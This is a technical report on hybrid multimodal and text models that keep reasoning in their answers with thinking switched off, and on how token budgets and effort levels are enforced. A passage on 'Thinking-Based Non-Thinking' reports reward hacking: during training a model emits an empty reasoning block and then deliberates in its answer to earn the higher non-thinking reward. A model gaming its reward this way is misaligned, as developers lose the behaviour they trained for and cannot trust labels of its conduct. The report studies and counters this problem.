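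All 2,500 responses came from versions of Hy3-Vision, a Tencent model, so they can't show whether the judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, is more lenient when grading its own answers. But the bias would have to be very large to change the main finding. If the judge had missed half of its own failures, its true failure rate with thinking off would be about 14%, still well below the 22% of Opus 4.8. The judge also gave a high failure rate to an older model from the same company, Seed-1.6-Vision, finding failures in 30% of its non-thinking answers.

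A more basic limitation is that the judge reads only the answer, not the reasoning block. If a model writes "wait, let me look again" in both modes, the words count as leakage only with thinking off, when they appear in the answer instead of the block. The comparison is useful to a developer who wants clean replies, but part of the gap between the modes reflects where a model puts its reasoning, not how much it produces.

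The leakage label also excludes neatly structured reasoning. If a model works through a chart problem under the headings "Step 1" and "Step 2", without hesitating or talking to itself, the judge treats this as an acceptable explanation. Lei and colleagues' explicit inference rate would count it, because that rate includes any computation or comparison before the answer. By that measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended text questions with thinking disabled. GPT-5.5's leakage rate of 0.3% shows that it rarely thinks aloud with thinking off, but it may still write out steps in polished form.

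In some of the comparisons, "non-thinking" may mean the lowest available effort level rather than thinking switched fully off. For models that run on their makers' servers, Wang and colleagues used whatever reasoning modes or effort controls the API offered.

Two of the 25 pairs, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-32B, probably each compare two different models rather than one model with thinking switched on and off. Qwen released the Qwen3-VL series as separate Instruct and Thinking models, and the Instruct models should answer directly. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* lists the two 8B versions as different sets of weights, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives their results in separate tables. Wang and colleagues also mention Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct when describing how they gathered training data. The gaps for these two pairs, 30.9 and 30.2 points, therefore probably reflect differences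 in training as well as in mode. Without them, 15 of the other 23 gaps still exceed 20 points.

An Instruct model has no switch for turning thinking off, so deliberation in its answers doesn't mean that a control failed. The model may have learned to reason in its answers. *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) describes text-only Instruct models that write thousands of tokens on competition mathematics, including expressions of hesitation and self-questioning. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 version did with thinking off. A buyer who compares "non-thinking" scores may therefore be comparing models that do very different amounts of written reasoning.

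### How much the models write with thinking off

PatternEval counts one "let me look again" the same as ten paragraphs of deliberation, so it doesn't measure how much a model reasons. Token counts do, although the available ones come mainly from open-weight models and text questions. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 744 tokens with thinking on and 153 with it off for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with single-number answers. Turning thinking off cut token use by about four fifths, but 153 tokens is still enough for a worked solution. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that the same model wrote thousands of tokens with thinking off on the much harder AIME24 problems. A developer who measures the cost of non-thinking mode on easy questions could badly underestimate it for hard ones.

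With the right model and instruction, replies can be much shorter. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which two separate models received 500 GSM8K problems and an instruction not to reason. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 24 tokens, close to a bare answer, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 575. The test used a written instruction rather than a thinking switch, and the instruction worked only on the model trained to answer directly.

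Wang and colleagues report how failures in multimodal models vary with answer length. In the longest sixth of responses, about 86% of the incorrect non-thinking answers and 56% of the correct ones had at least one failure. With thinking on, the figures were 52% and 22%. Long answers may come from harder questions, so shortening them wouldn't necessarily remove the failures. But a developer looking for leaked reasoning in a large set of non-thinking answers could sensibly start with the longest.

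### Training models to leak less

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the failures with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 44,200 prompts in mathematics, logic and document reading.

One version of the training scored correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. Accuracy rose, but so did the failure rate. On PatternEval, the 4B model's Trigger rate rose from 44.22% to 51.55%, and its leakage rate from 25.80% to 33.83%. The score did not penalize reasoning in the answer, and working through a problem there may have helped the model find the solution.

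The other version, PatternRL, added small penalties for the four failures. Leakage and repetition each lowered an answer's score by 0.05, and contradiction and performative reasoning by 0.02 each, up to a total of 0.1. A second model, PatternRM, predicted which failures an answer contained. It was a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained on 52,344 different examples for which three judge models had agreed on all four labels. PatternRM checked only 60% of the answers to reduce computing time, so a correct answer with leaked reasoning scored 0.97 on average, compared with 1 for a clean correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

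| Model and training | Any failure | Leakage | Repetition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 44.22% | 25.80% | 33.00% | 45.71% |
| 4B, correctness only | 51.55% | 33.83% | 43.77% | 48.05% |
| 4B, with penalties | 38.47% | 24.51% | 18.84% | 47.30% |
| 8B, before training | 36.77% | 23.44% | 25.34% | 49.37% |
| 8B, correctness only | 44.33% | 31.50% | 36.27% | 50.57% |
| 8B, with penalties | 29.98% | 17.23% | 15.24% | 50.71% |

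The penalties prevented the increase and brought the Trigger rate below its starting point in both models. In the 4B model, however, most of the improvement came from less repetition, and leakage was only 1.3 points lower than before training. In the 8B model, leakage fell by 6.2 points, but about one answer in six still contained some.

The penalties never affected wrong answers, which scored 0 with or without leaked reasoning because the final score couldn't go below zero. Yet Wang and colleagues found the most failures among wrong answers. Letting the score go negative would penalise these answers too, but it might also discourage a small model from working through problems it can solve only in writing.

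Training with the penalties produced cleaner answers but slightly lower scores on other tests. On ten benchmarks of reasoning and document reading, the 8B model averaged 78.9% with the penalties and 79.6% with correctness-only training, while the 4B model averaged 76.0% and 77.9%. Each result comes from a single training run. Seed-2.0-Pro both helped label the examples for PatternRM and judged the trained models, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular standard for a clean answer.

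### Computation that no switch removes

Even to produce a one-word answer, the model has to process the image and the question through all its layers. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that language models generate their final answers in the same way as their reasoning tokens. The two differ in purpose and position in the text, but the model has no separate reasoning mechanism that a switch could turn off.

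Dai and Fan found traces of this internal work in six open-weight models. They looked at the numerical state inside each model at the last token of the prompt, before it began its answer. A simple linear formula could recover the number of items from that state. In the early layers, the rounded result matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Changing the number at the last token didn't change the answer, so the models don't necessarily use it in that form. In three of the models, though, shifting it across the positions of the items did change the answer.

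Models can also do more of this work when they have more tokens to process. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested thirteen leading models with filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, in place of written reasoning. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model extra computation before it answers. Many of the models, including Claude Opus and Gemini 3 models, became significantly more accurate.

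In another of the paper's tests, models had to multiply numbers while also meeting a hidden condition about what the answer was divisible by, so they had to work out a property of the answer before writing it. Filler tokens helped Claude Opus 4.5 do this for the easiest conditions without making its multiplication less accurate, and the text didn't show whether it had done the calculation. These were text problems with special prompts, and ordinary requests with thinking off don't include a hundred filler numbers. But a developer who turns thinking off and gets only "South" can't tell from that reply whether the model compared the growth rates or guessed.

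## Why does reasoning persist after it is switched off?

Training only partly separates a hybrid model's thinking and non-thinking modes, because they share the same weights. The model learns long reasoning from some examples and short answers from others, and the reasoning carries over into non-thinking mode. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this carry-over, because it rewards correct answers and writing out reasoning helps the model reach them.

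The experiments behind this explanation use open-weight, text-only models and mostly mathematics problems. Testing such causes requires retraining a model or changing its internal state, and makers of closed commercial models don't give outsiders the access to do either. The results therefore suggest why a commercial multimodal model might reason in its answers with thinking off, but they don't prove it.

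### How one model learns two modes

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model questions with finished responses and adjust its weights to make those responses more likely. A thinking example has long reasoning between opening and closing tags, followed by the answer. A non-thinking example has an empty reasoning block followed by a short solution. Some developers also add a control marker to the question, such as the word "no_think".

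Thinking and non-thinking examples train the same weights, and no rule stops the model from reasoning after an empty thinking block. The non-thinking examples in mathematics are short worked solutions rather than bare answers, so the model learns to write some steps in either mode.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning, often with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A program checks the final answer of each response in a group, all to the same question, and assigns a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

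Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the same answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned in the thinking block, in the visible answer or not at all.

### Interference from thinking examples

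With thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME24. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports less than half as many, 1,729, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 184 times across its non-thinking responses, while the instruct model never used them. A separate language model, used as a judge, found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking responses of three Qwen3 models, depending on the model and benchmark.

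This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because Qwen3-8B belongs to a newer generation, was trained differently, and solved 24% of the problems against 7% for the instruct model. The researchers therefore also ran a matched experiment, in which they fine-tuned three copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples each. One copy received only thinking examples, one received only non-thinking examples, and the hybrid received five thinking examples for every four non-thinking ones. The table shows how each copy performed on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

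| Training examples | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 86.7% | 4,341 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Non-thinking only | Not tested | Not tested | 53.1% | 430 |
| Both (hybrid) | 86.1% | 4,539 | 77.4% | 2,971 |

With thinking on, the hybrid performed almost exactly like the model trained only to think. With thinking off, it wrote nearly seven times as much as the model trained only to answer directly, and its accuracy was 24 points higher. Much of the extra text was evidently useful reasoning. The thinking examples are the most likely cause, although the hybrid was also trained on fewer non-thinking examples (about 36,000 instead of 80,000), and so was trained less on short answers. On AIME24, one table in the study lists 854 non-thinking tokens for the same hybrid and another lists 5,744, so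 it is unclear from the study whether the pattern holds on harder problems.

Further experiments identified four changes in training that shorten non-thinking answers. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 with thinking off.

| Change in training | Number of examples | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | From 20,000 to 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
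| Thinking and non-thinking examples use different questions instead of the same ones | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| Two non-thinking examples per thinking example instead of roughly one | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first, then a mixture, instead of a mixture throughout | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

The first change has a large effect in mathematics but may not carry over to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model wrote 4,583 tokens after training on 140,000 examples, compared with 5,503 after 20,000. A Llama model trained in the same way wrote more on GPQA after 140,000 examples than after 20,000. All the training examples were mathematical, so the models may have learned to answer directly only on similar questions. If the same happens in multimodal models, a model could answer directly about charts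 but still reason before answering about unusual photographs.

Using different questions for the two modes helped Qwen but made little difference to Llama. With 40,000 examples, Llama's answers shortened only from 1,118 to 1,097 tokens.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* proposes an interference hypothesis to explain why the order of training matters. Long reasoning examples contain many more tokens than short answers, so when the two are mixed, the reasoning examples may dominate the changes to the weights. If a model has already learned to reason, then in the second phase it only has to learn when to do so. The study offers this as a plausible interpretation and did not test it directly.

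The study's final recipe combines the two-phase order with 140,000 examples. Compared with a mixture of 80,000 examples, it cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. Adding examples alone had already reduced the length to 776 tokens, so the change in order accounts for less than half of the reduction in length.

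On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the recipe cut non-thinking answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the instruct model's 66.3%. The longer answers had probably contained reasoning that the model needed to answer correctly.

### Rewards for an empty reasoning block

Some developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to skip thinking when it can answer without it. They reward a correct answer more if the model gives it without thinking. A simple way to tell the two modes apart during training is to check whether the response begins by closing the reasoning block.

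*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to close a loophole in this check. The model can close the block immediately, reason at length in the answer and still receive the larger reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing what the designers intended. In one example, the model started its response with the closing tag, then wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" as it reasoned, and wrote the closing tag again when it had finished reasoning.

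An earlier method called AutoThink did nothing to prevent reasoning in responses that counted as non-thinking. On AIME24, a model from the first stage of AutoThink training averaged 10,845 tokens in these responses and 11,976 in thinking ones, so the label had almost no connection with the amount of reasoning.

A single length limit on all non-thinking responses works badly as a remedy. A limit low enough to catch long deliberation over 1 + 1 would also reject a direct solution to a competition problem. A limit high enough to allow that solution would let the model deliberate freely over easy sums.

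Gan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each question. During training, the model writes several responses to the question, some with thinking and some without. In the thinking responses, the text after the reasoning block should contain only a clean solution, so its length indicates how many tokens a direct answer needs. The limit is twice the average length of these solutions:

Limit for a question = 2 × average length of the solutions that follow a reasoning block

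If none of the responses uses thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are as follows.

| Response | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Without thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

In the paper's example, a model has to simplify a nested fraction. The original model wrote 1,342 tokens of reasoning and then a solution of 479 tokens. If this were the only thinking response in the group, the limit would be 958 tokens. The trained model later produced a direct solution of 579 tokens, which would fit. An answer that included the 1,342 tokens of reasoning would exceed the limit and receive −2 even if it was correct.

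To test whether the limit mattered, Gan and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with and without it. They measured how often words such as "wait" appeared in responses labelled as non-thinking. Without the limit, the rate was 3.9% after 100 training steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. With the limit, it was 0%, 7.2% and 5.1%. A developer who checked the model only early in training could have missed the problem.

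Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the limit averaged 837 tokens per non-thinking response. AutoThink averaged 5,876 after its first stage and 2,570 after its last. Another method, Thinkless, reached 402 tokens, but it began with supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples, roughly 50 times the number of problems in the reinforcement learning set.

The method limits response length but doesn't detect reasoning. A response can contain several hundred tokens of calculation without exceeding the limit or using the word "wait". The limit would also rise if the model began to deliberate in the solutions that follow its reasoning blocks. Gan and colleagues report that the share of non-thinking responses containing words that signal reasoning stayed below 10% on every benchmark. On AIME24, however, the model skipped thinking in only 1.7% of its responses, so the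 figure for that benchmark is based on few cases.

### Tracing non-thinking gains back to thinking mode

Reasoning can also return when the reward has no bonus for skipping the thinking block. Researchers often train hybrid models further in non-thinking mode alone and report that the models then solve more problems in that mode. The models might have become better at answering directly, or they might have begun to use the reasoning they had learned for thinking mode.

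In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) tried to measure how much of a gain in non-thinking mode depends on behaviour already available in thinking mode. They call this part of the gain "thinking leakage". The term refers to a cause inside the model, unlike reasoning leakage, which is visible in the answer.

They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in non-thinking mode with GRPO, with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They tested checkpoints (saved versions of the models) on 120 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem.

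#### Finding the direction

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. Liu and Honavar ran each original model in both modes, averaged its activations at layer 20 over the tokens it generated, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = average activation with thinking on − average activation with thinking off

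If each token had two numbers instead of 4,096, averages of (3, 5) with thinking and (1, 4) without would give *v* = (2, 1). This vector points from the model's average non-thinking state to its average thinking state. It also sets a scale, with the original non-thinking state at 0 and the original thinking state at 1.

Training in non-thinking mode usually moved the model along this direction. Checkpoints that followed it more closely tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. In Qwen3-8B, GRPO reduced the distance between the two modes by more than half, mainly by moving the non-thinking mode toward the thinking mode. The non-thinking average moved by 66% of the original distance, while the thinking average moved by only 10%. These measurements can't show whether the movement caused the higher accuracy, so the next two experiments change the activations directly.

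#### Steering the original model

In the first experiment, Liu and Honavar took the original models with thinking off and added a multiple of *v* to the activations at every generated token. This technique, called steering, leaves the weights unchanged. If accuracy rises as much as it does after training, the model already had the ability, and shifting its activations toward its thinking state is enough to bring it out.

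The best setting reproduced 92% to 110% of the gain of the best trained checkpoint, depending on the model. It also closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the original non-thinking and thinking modes. As a control, the researchers steered toward the clean solutions that follow a reasoning block, which produced no comparable gain. The improvement therefore depended on the deliberation in thinking mode, not just on better-written solutions.

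Steering shows what a push toward thinking can do, but it doesn't show that training worked this way. The best settings pushed the models 1.5 to 2 times the full distance between the modes, further than GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B. For each point of accuracy gained, steered models also used 1.5 to 1.9 times as many words that signal reasoning as trained models did.

#### Undoing the movement in trained models

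The second experiment, counter-steering, tests whether the trained models rely on their movement along *v*. Liu and Honavar measured how far each checkpoint had moved and subtracted that amount while the model generated its answer. Any improvement that didn't depend on the movement should remain.

The analysis focused on nine checkpoints that had become more accurate and had moved toward the thinking state. On average, counter-steering removed 54.5% of their accuracy gain and 63.8% of the increase in reasoning words.

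Three checks make it unlikely that interfering with the model's activations lowered accuracy simply by damaging the model. Equally large changes in a random direction had almost no effect. Two other checkpoints had become less accurate and moved away from the thinking state in training, and reversing that movement made them more accurate. Some counter-steered responses got stuck in repetition, but about nine-tenths of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers counted only responses that ended normally.

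#### The leakage ratio

The leakage ratio expresses the loss from counter-steering as a share of the original gain:

Leakage ratio = (accuracy after training − accuracy after counter-steering) ÷ (accuracy after training − accuracy before training)

Suppose training raises a model's non-thinking accuracy from 25% to 45%, and counter-steering lowers it to 34%. The model has lost 11 of the 20 points it gained, so the ratio is 55%.

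Across the nine checkpoints, the share of the gain that depended on the thinking direction ranged from 42% to 79%, with the highest value in a self-distilled checkpoint. It was about 60% for supervised fine-tuning, which is the least surprising result because those models had trained on written reasoning. It was still about 50% for GRPO, which used no such examples.

Some of the remaining gain may also come from thinking mode rather than from a new ability to answer directly, because a single direction may miss other parts of the thinking state. The ratio therefore measures dependence on that direction, not on thinking mode as a whole. The estimate was at least consistent when the researchers reversed the test. Steering the original models by the same distance that training had moved the checkpoints produced gains that differed from the counter-steering losses by an average of only 2.6 percentage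 points.

### How training weakens the off signal

Zhu, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO in non-thinking mode, using a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. On 90 AIME problems with thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, its average response grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" increased from 1.3 to 13.0 per response.

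Zhu and colleagues then tested the effect of swapping activations between the original and trained versions of the 8B model. While one version wrote a response, the other processed the same tokens, and the researchers copied its activations into the first version, but only along the eight directions at each layer that best separate thinking from non-thinking mode. Copying the original model's values into the trained model lowered its accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of its gain over the original model's 18.9%. Copying the trained model's values into the original model gave it 50% of that gain. Using eight random directions instead had almost no effect on the trained model's accuracy.

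The 75% is higher than the roughly 50% that Liu and Honavar found for GRPO, but the two figures measure different things. Liu and Honavar shifted activations along one direction at one layer, whereas Zhu and colleagues replaced eight directions at nearly every layer. When Zhu and colleagues replaced only one, they removed just 22% of the gain. Both studies show that non-thinking gains depend substantially on thinking mode, but the share varies with which activations the researchers count as part of that mode.

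The October study also shows how the off signal works inside these models. The empty reasoning block at the end of the prompt is four tokens long. Models draw information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads, and most of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B barely attend to the empty block. When the researchers blocked access to it for the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the difference between the model's token predictions and those of thinking mode shrank by 72%. Doing the same to random heads reduced the difference by only 3%.

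Reinforcement learning changed the model largely through the same heads. When Zhu and colleagues copied the output of one head from the trained 8B model into the original, that alone reproduced 44% of the shift toward thinking mode. The off switch in these models therefore depends on a small group of heads responding to four tokens. Further training can weaken that response even if the developer's request and the template stay the same.

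In a more extreme test, the researchers tripled the changes that training had made to the weights. A closing tag then appeared in 51% of non-thinking responses, compared with none of the original model's 1,260. The tag usually came about nine-tenths of the way through, where it would normally separate the reasoning from the answer, even though the template had already closed the reasoning block. No public evidence shows whether the stray thinking tags in Claude Opus 5's answers have the same cause.

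Multiplying the changes raised accuracy to at most 72%, below the 74% that the original model achieved with thinking on. We'd expect this if training had mainly restored access to an existing ability. But the enlarged changes take the model far beyond anything it encountered in training, so the test can only suggest where training was heading.

#### Why rewarding correct answers is enough

The rewards in this study included no bonus for skipping the reasoning block. To find out why training moved the model toward thinking, Zhu and colleagues collected 20 responses from the original Qwen3-8B to each of 256 questions and divided them into groups of five. A correct answer received +1 and a wrong answer −1. In a group with one correct response, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +1.79 and each wrong one −0.45.

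The researchers then used the original model to measure how closely each response resembled thinking mode, by comparing how likely the model was to write it with thinking on and with thinking off. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones. The difference was only 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on how many responses in the group were correct, but GRPO uses such differences to determine what to reinforce.

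A single training step on these responses moved the model's activations toward the thinking state by 0.75% of the distance between the modes. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, they moved slightly in the opposite direction. The shift therefore depended on which responses the training rewarded, and simply training on the model's own text wouldn't have caused it.

This fits the PatternEval experiment, in which training small multimodal models with rewards only for correct answers increased leaked reasoning. The experiment is the closest evidence that the same pressure exists when questions include images, although Wang and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations.

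### The cost of cleaner separation

Developers can make non-thinking answers shorter by adding more non-thinking examples, but this may weaken thinking mode. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with thinking on solved 31.3% of AIME24 problems when two-thirds of its 80,000 training examples were thinking examples, and 20.6% when one-fifth were. But because the total was fixed, the second model saw about 37,000 fewer thinking examples, which could explain the loss by itself.

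In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) removed this problem by keeping the number of thinking examples at 1,500. They varied the number of non-thinking examples from 375 to 6,000 and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each combination. The non-thinking examples were school mathematics problems, and the thinking examples were much harder. They also tried three orders of training: thinking examples first, non-thinking examples first, and the two interleaved.

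| Non-thinking examples | Accuracy on hard problems, thinking on | Accuracy on school problems, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 22.4% | 68.5% |
| 500 | 22.2% | 68.0% |
| 750 | 21.6% | 69.6% |
| 1,500 | 19.2% | 68.3% |
| 3,000 | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| 4,500 | 19.8% | 70.5% |
| 6,000 | 19.9% | 70.1% |

Each figure is an average over the three orders. Thinking accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about nine of the 375 test questions, between the smallest and largest sets of non-thinking examples. The decline wasn't steady, and accuracy was lowest at 3,000 examples. Every model had the same number of thinking examples, so the extra non-thinking examples must have interfered in some way.

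When the model was trained on 6,000 non-thinking examples instead of 375, its responses were 28% shorter with thinking off, but also 19% shorter with thinking on. Training it to answer briefly may therefore have taught it to stop reasoning too early in thinking mode, which would be the reverse of the interference that makes non-thinking answers too long.

Across all combinations of training order and number of examples, higher accuracy in one mode tended to go with lower accuracy in the other (a correlation of −0.58), though this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation. Training order mattered less. Interleaving the examples gave the highest or joint highest average in both modes, but the three orders differed by less than one percentage point.

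Cao and colleagues studied only mathematics, in one small model that already had both modes. A company with far more data and larger models may be able to avoid most of the loss. *Path-Lock Expert* also proposes a remedy, separating the modes in the model's architecture so that they interfere less. Without such a remedy, a company that cares most about its scores with thinking on has a reason to tolerate some reasoning with thinking off.

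## Do token budgets and effort levels hold?

Serving software can enforce a thinking limit exactly by counting tokens and stopping the model when it reaches the limit. A budget or effort level that the model follows only from training is less exact. Higher settings usually raise the average amount of thinking, but the average doesn't show whether individual requests stay within a budget. Nobody appears to have published how often commercial models exceed their budgets when working on images, or by how much.

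### Limits that software enforces

The simplest limit is the cap on the whole output, which can cut off the answer. When that happens, Claude's API returns the stop reason "max_tokens", which software can detect. Anthropic advises raising the cap if the request needed the reasoning, and lowering the effort level if the model was overthinking. A cap high enough to fit the answer can also allow a very expensive response. For Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels, Anthropic suggests starting with a cap of 64,000 tokens.

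In the forum post *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a developer reported that the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B fell into long reasoning loops on document images dense with data and used up its whole output allowance before starting the answer. The developer tried to set a thinking budget in vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, but the setting had no effect and caused no error. This is one report about one version, but it shows that a limit can fail if the software never reads the setting.

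A model can score lower when it thinks under a tight token cap than when it doesn't think at all. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) tests an open-weight multimodal model on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. The model scored 68.9% without thinking but only 61.6% with thinking capped at 1,024 tokens. Its score rose to 67.7% with about 2,000 tokens, 72.3% with 4,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. The tightest cap probably cut off many responses before the model gave an answer. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) found that 78% to 100% of responses were unfinished at 1,024 tokens in a text-only test of small open-weight models.

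Forced closing avoids this problem by limiting only the reasoning block. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one way to do it. The software counts the tokens in the block and, when the count reaches the budget, sets the score of every token except the closing tag to minus infinity. The model can then produce only that tag, after which it writes an answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

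Sun, Kwon and colleagues explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) that Qwen3 uses a similar forced stop. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) applies this stop at budgets from 64 to 2,048 tokens by ending the reasoning and adding Qwen3's own stop phrase. The model can keep reasoning in its answer after a forced stop, so a developer still needs a cap on the whole output to limit the cost.

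Stopping a model's reasoning early doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), a study of open-weight models on programming tasks, most models improved sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. Qwen3-8B and two other models scored higher when forced to stop at a suitable point than when they reasoned freely. Writing the budget into the prompt did not reliably keep the models within it.

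Closing the reasoning block after zero tokens isn't always equivalent to turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tests forced closing on 13 open-weight multimodal models. For some of them, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, the zero-budget prompt still contains an effort instruction or a flag for thinking mode, so it differs from the prompt used with thinking off. With a budget of zero, these models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video than with thinking off.

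### Limits that the model has to follow

A model trained only on complete reasoning may perform badly when its reasoning is cut off. Developers can prepare it with examples in which the reasoning breaks off early and a full answer follows. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* reports that NVIDIA fine-tuned its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra partly to prepare it for hard budgets. The software first prompts the model to finish near the chosen limit, then closes the reasoning block itself if the model doesn't.

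Another approach is to train the model to track its own budget. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, an open-weight text model, writes notes about its token use as it reasons. FriendliAI's *Seed OSS 36B Instruct* gives an example with a 512-token budget. The model records 129 tokens used and 383 remaining, then 258 and 254, then 393 and 119. It then notes that the budget is exhausted, closes the reasoning block and answers. If the developer sets no budget, the reasoning length is unlimited.

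In vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B*, the answer with a budget of zero begins by stating that the budget is 0, a sentence that a developer who wants clean output would have to remove. These examples show how the tracking works, but they don't measure how often Seed-OSS stops on time. *BudgetThinker* (2025) argues that such repeated notes are needed because stating the budget once at the start isn't enough, and it trains models with special tokens that indicate how much remains.

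Effort levels usually involve no count at all. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains them, but its open-weight gpt-oss models receive the level as a line in the system prompt. Raschka describes two ways to teach a model what such a line means. Developers can fine-tune it on examples with the desired amount of reasoning for each level, or they can use reinforcement learning with a larger penalty on length at lower levels. The open-weight model Inkling learned from a cost per token that depended on the requested effort *e*. Its maker, Thinking Machines Lab, hasn't published the exact formula, but a simple version would be:

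Reward = correctness − λ(*e*) × number of tokens

Here λ(*e*) is the penalty for each token, which is higher at low effort. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 85%, a gain of 0.05. With a low-effort penalty of 0.0001 per token, the total penalty would be 0.1, so training would discourage the extra tokens. With a high-effort penalty of 0.00001, the total would be 0.01, so training would encourage them. Because the gain from more tokens varies by question, the same effort level can produce very different amounts of thinking.

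Other makers train effort levels differently. Sun and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 learned from penalties for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. DeepSeek-V4 learned from several specialist models, each trained with its own length penalty. Two models can therefore both have a level called "high" that they learned in different ways.

Anthropic says that Claude still thinks about hard problems at low effort. It warns that the older Claude models that accept a token budget may stop thinking well before they reach it. If Claude thinks between tool calls, the budget can exceed the output cap, because the budget covers all the thinking in the turn while the cap applies to each request. Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes how far a model might miss its budget.

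### Measuring whether a budget holds

A useful test of a budget reports how many requests exceed it and by how much:

Share over budget = requests over budget ÷ all requests

Overrun = (thinking tokens − budget) ÷ budget, for each request over budget

Effort levels have no numerical limit, so a tester can instead check whether a higher level produces more thinking on the same question. Because answers vary between runs, the tester should run each question several times at each level and count the questions on which the higher level produces more thinking on average.

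Suppose a company sets a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens for reading scanned invoices, and 90% of requests use 400 tokens while 10% use 3,000. The mean is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 660 tokens, well below the budget, so a company that checked only the average would miss that one request in ten uses nearly three times the budget. Those requests account for 45% of all the thinking tokens, and their users wait much longer.

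### How often and how far models go over

The best measurement on a commercial model uses text. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave models 30 business decisions and requested thinking limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Kraishan made 650 calls per setting through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies.

| Model | Average at 1,024 | Average at 4,096 | Average at 8,192 | Calls over the 1,024 limit |
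|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 | Not reported |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 | 79% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded any of the limits, even though Anthropic describes the budget as a target. But this was a weak test, because the model used an average of only 620 tokens even when the limit was 8,192. That means few of these questions would have needed more than 1,024 tokens, though a question about a dense technical drawing might.

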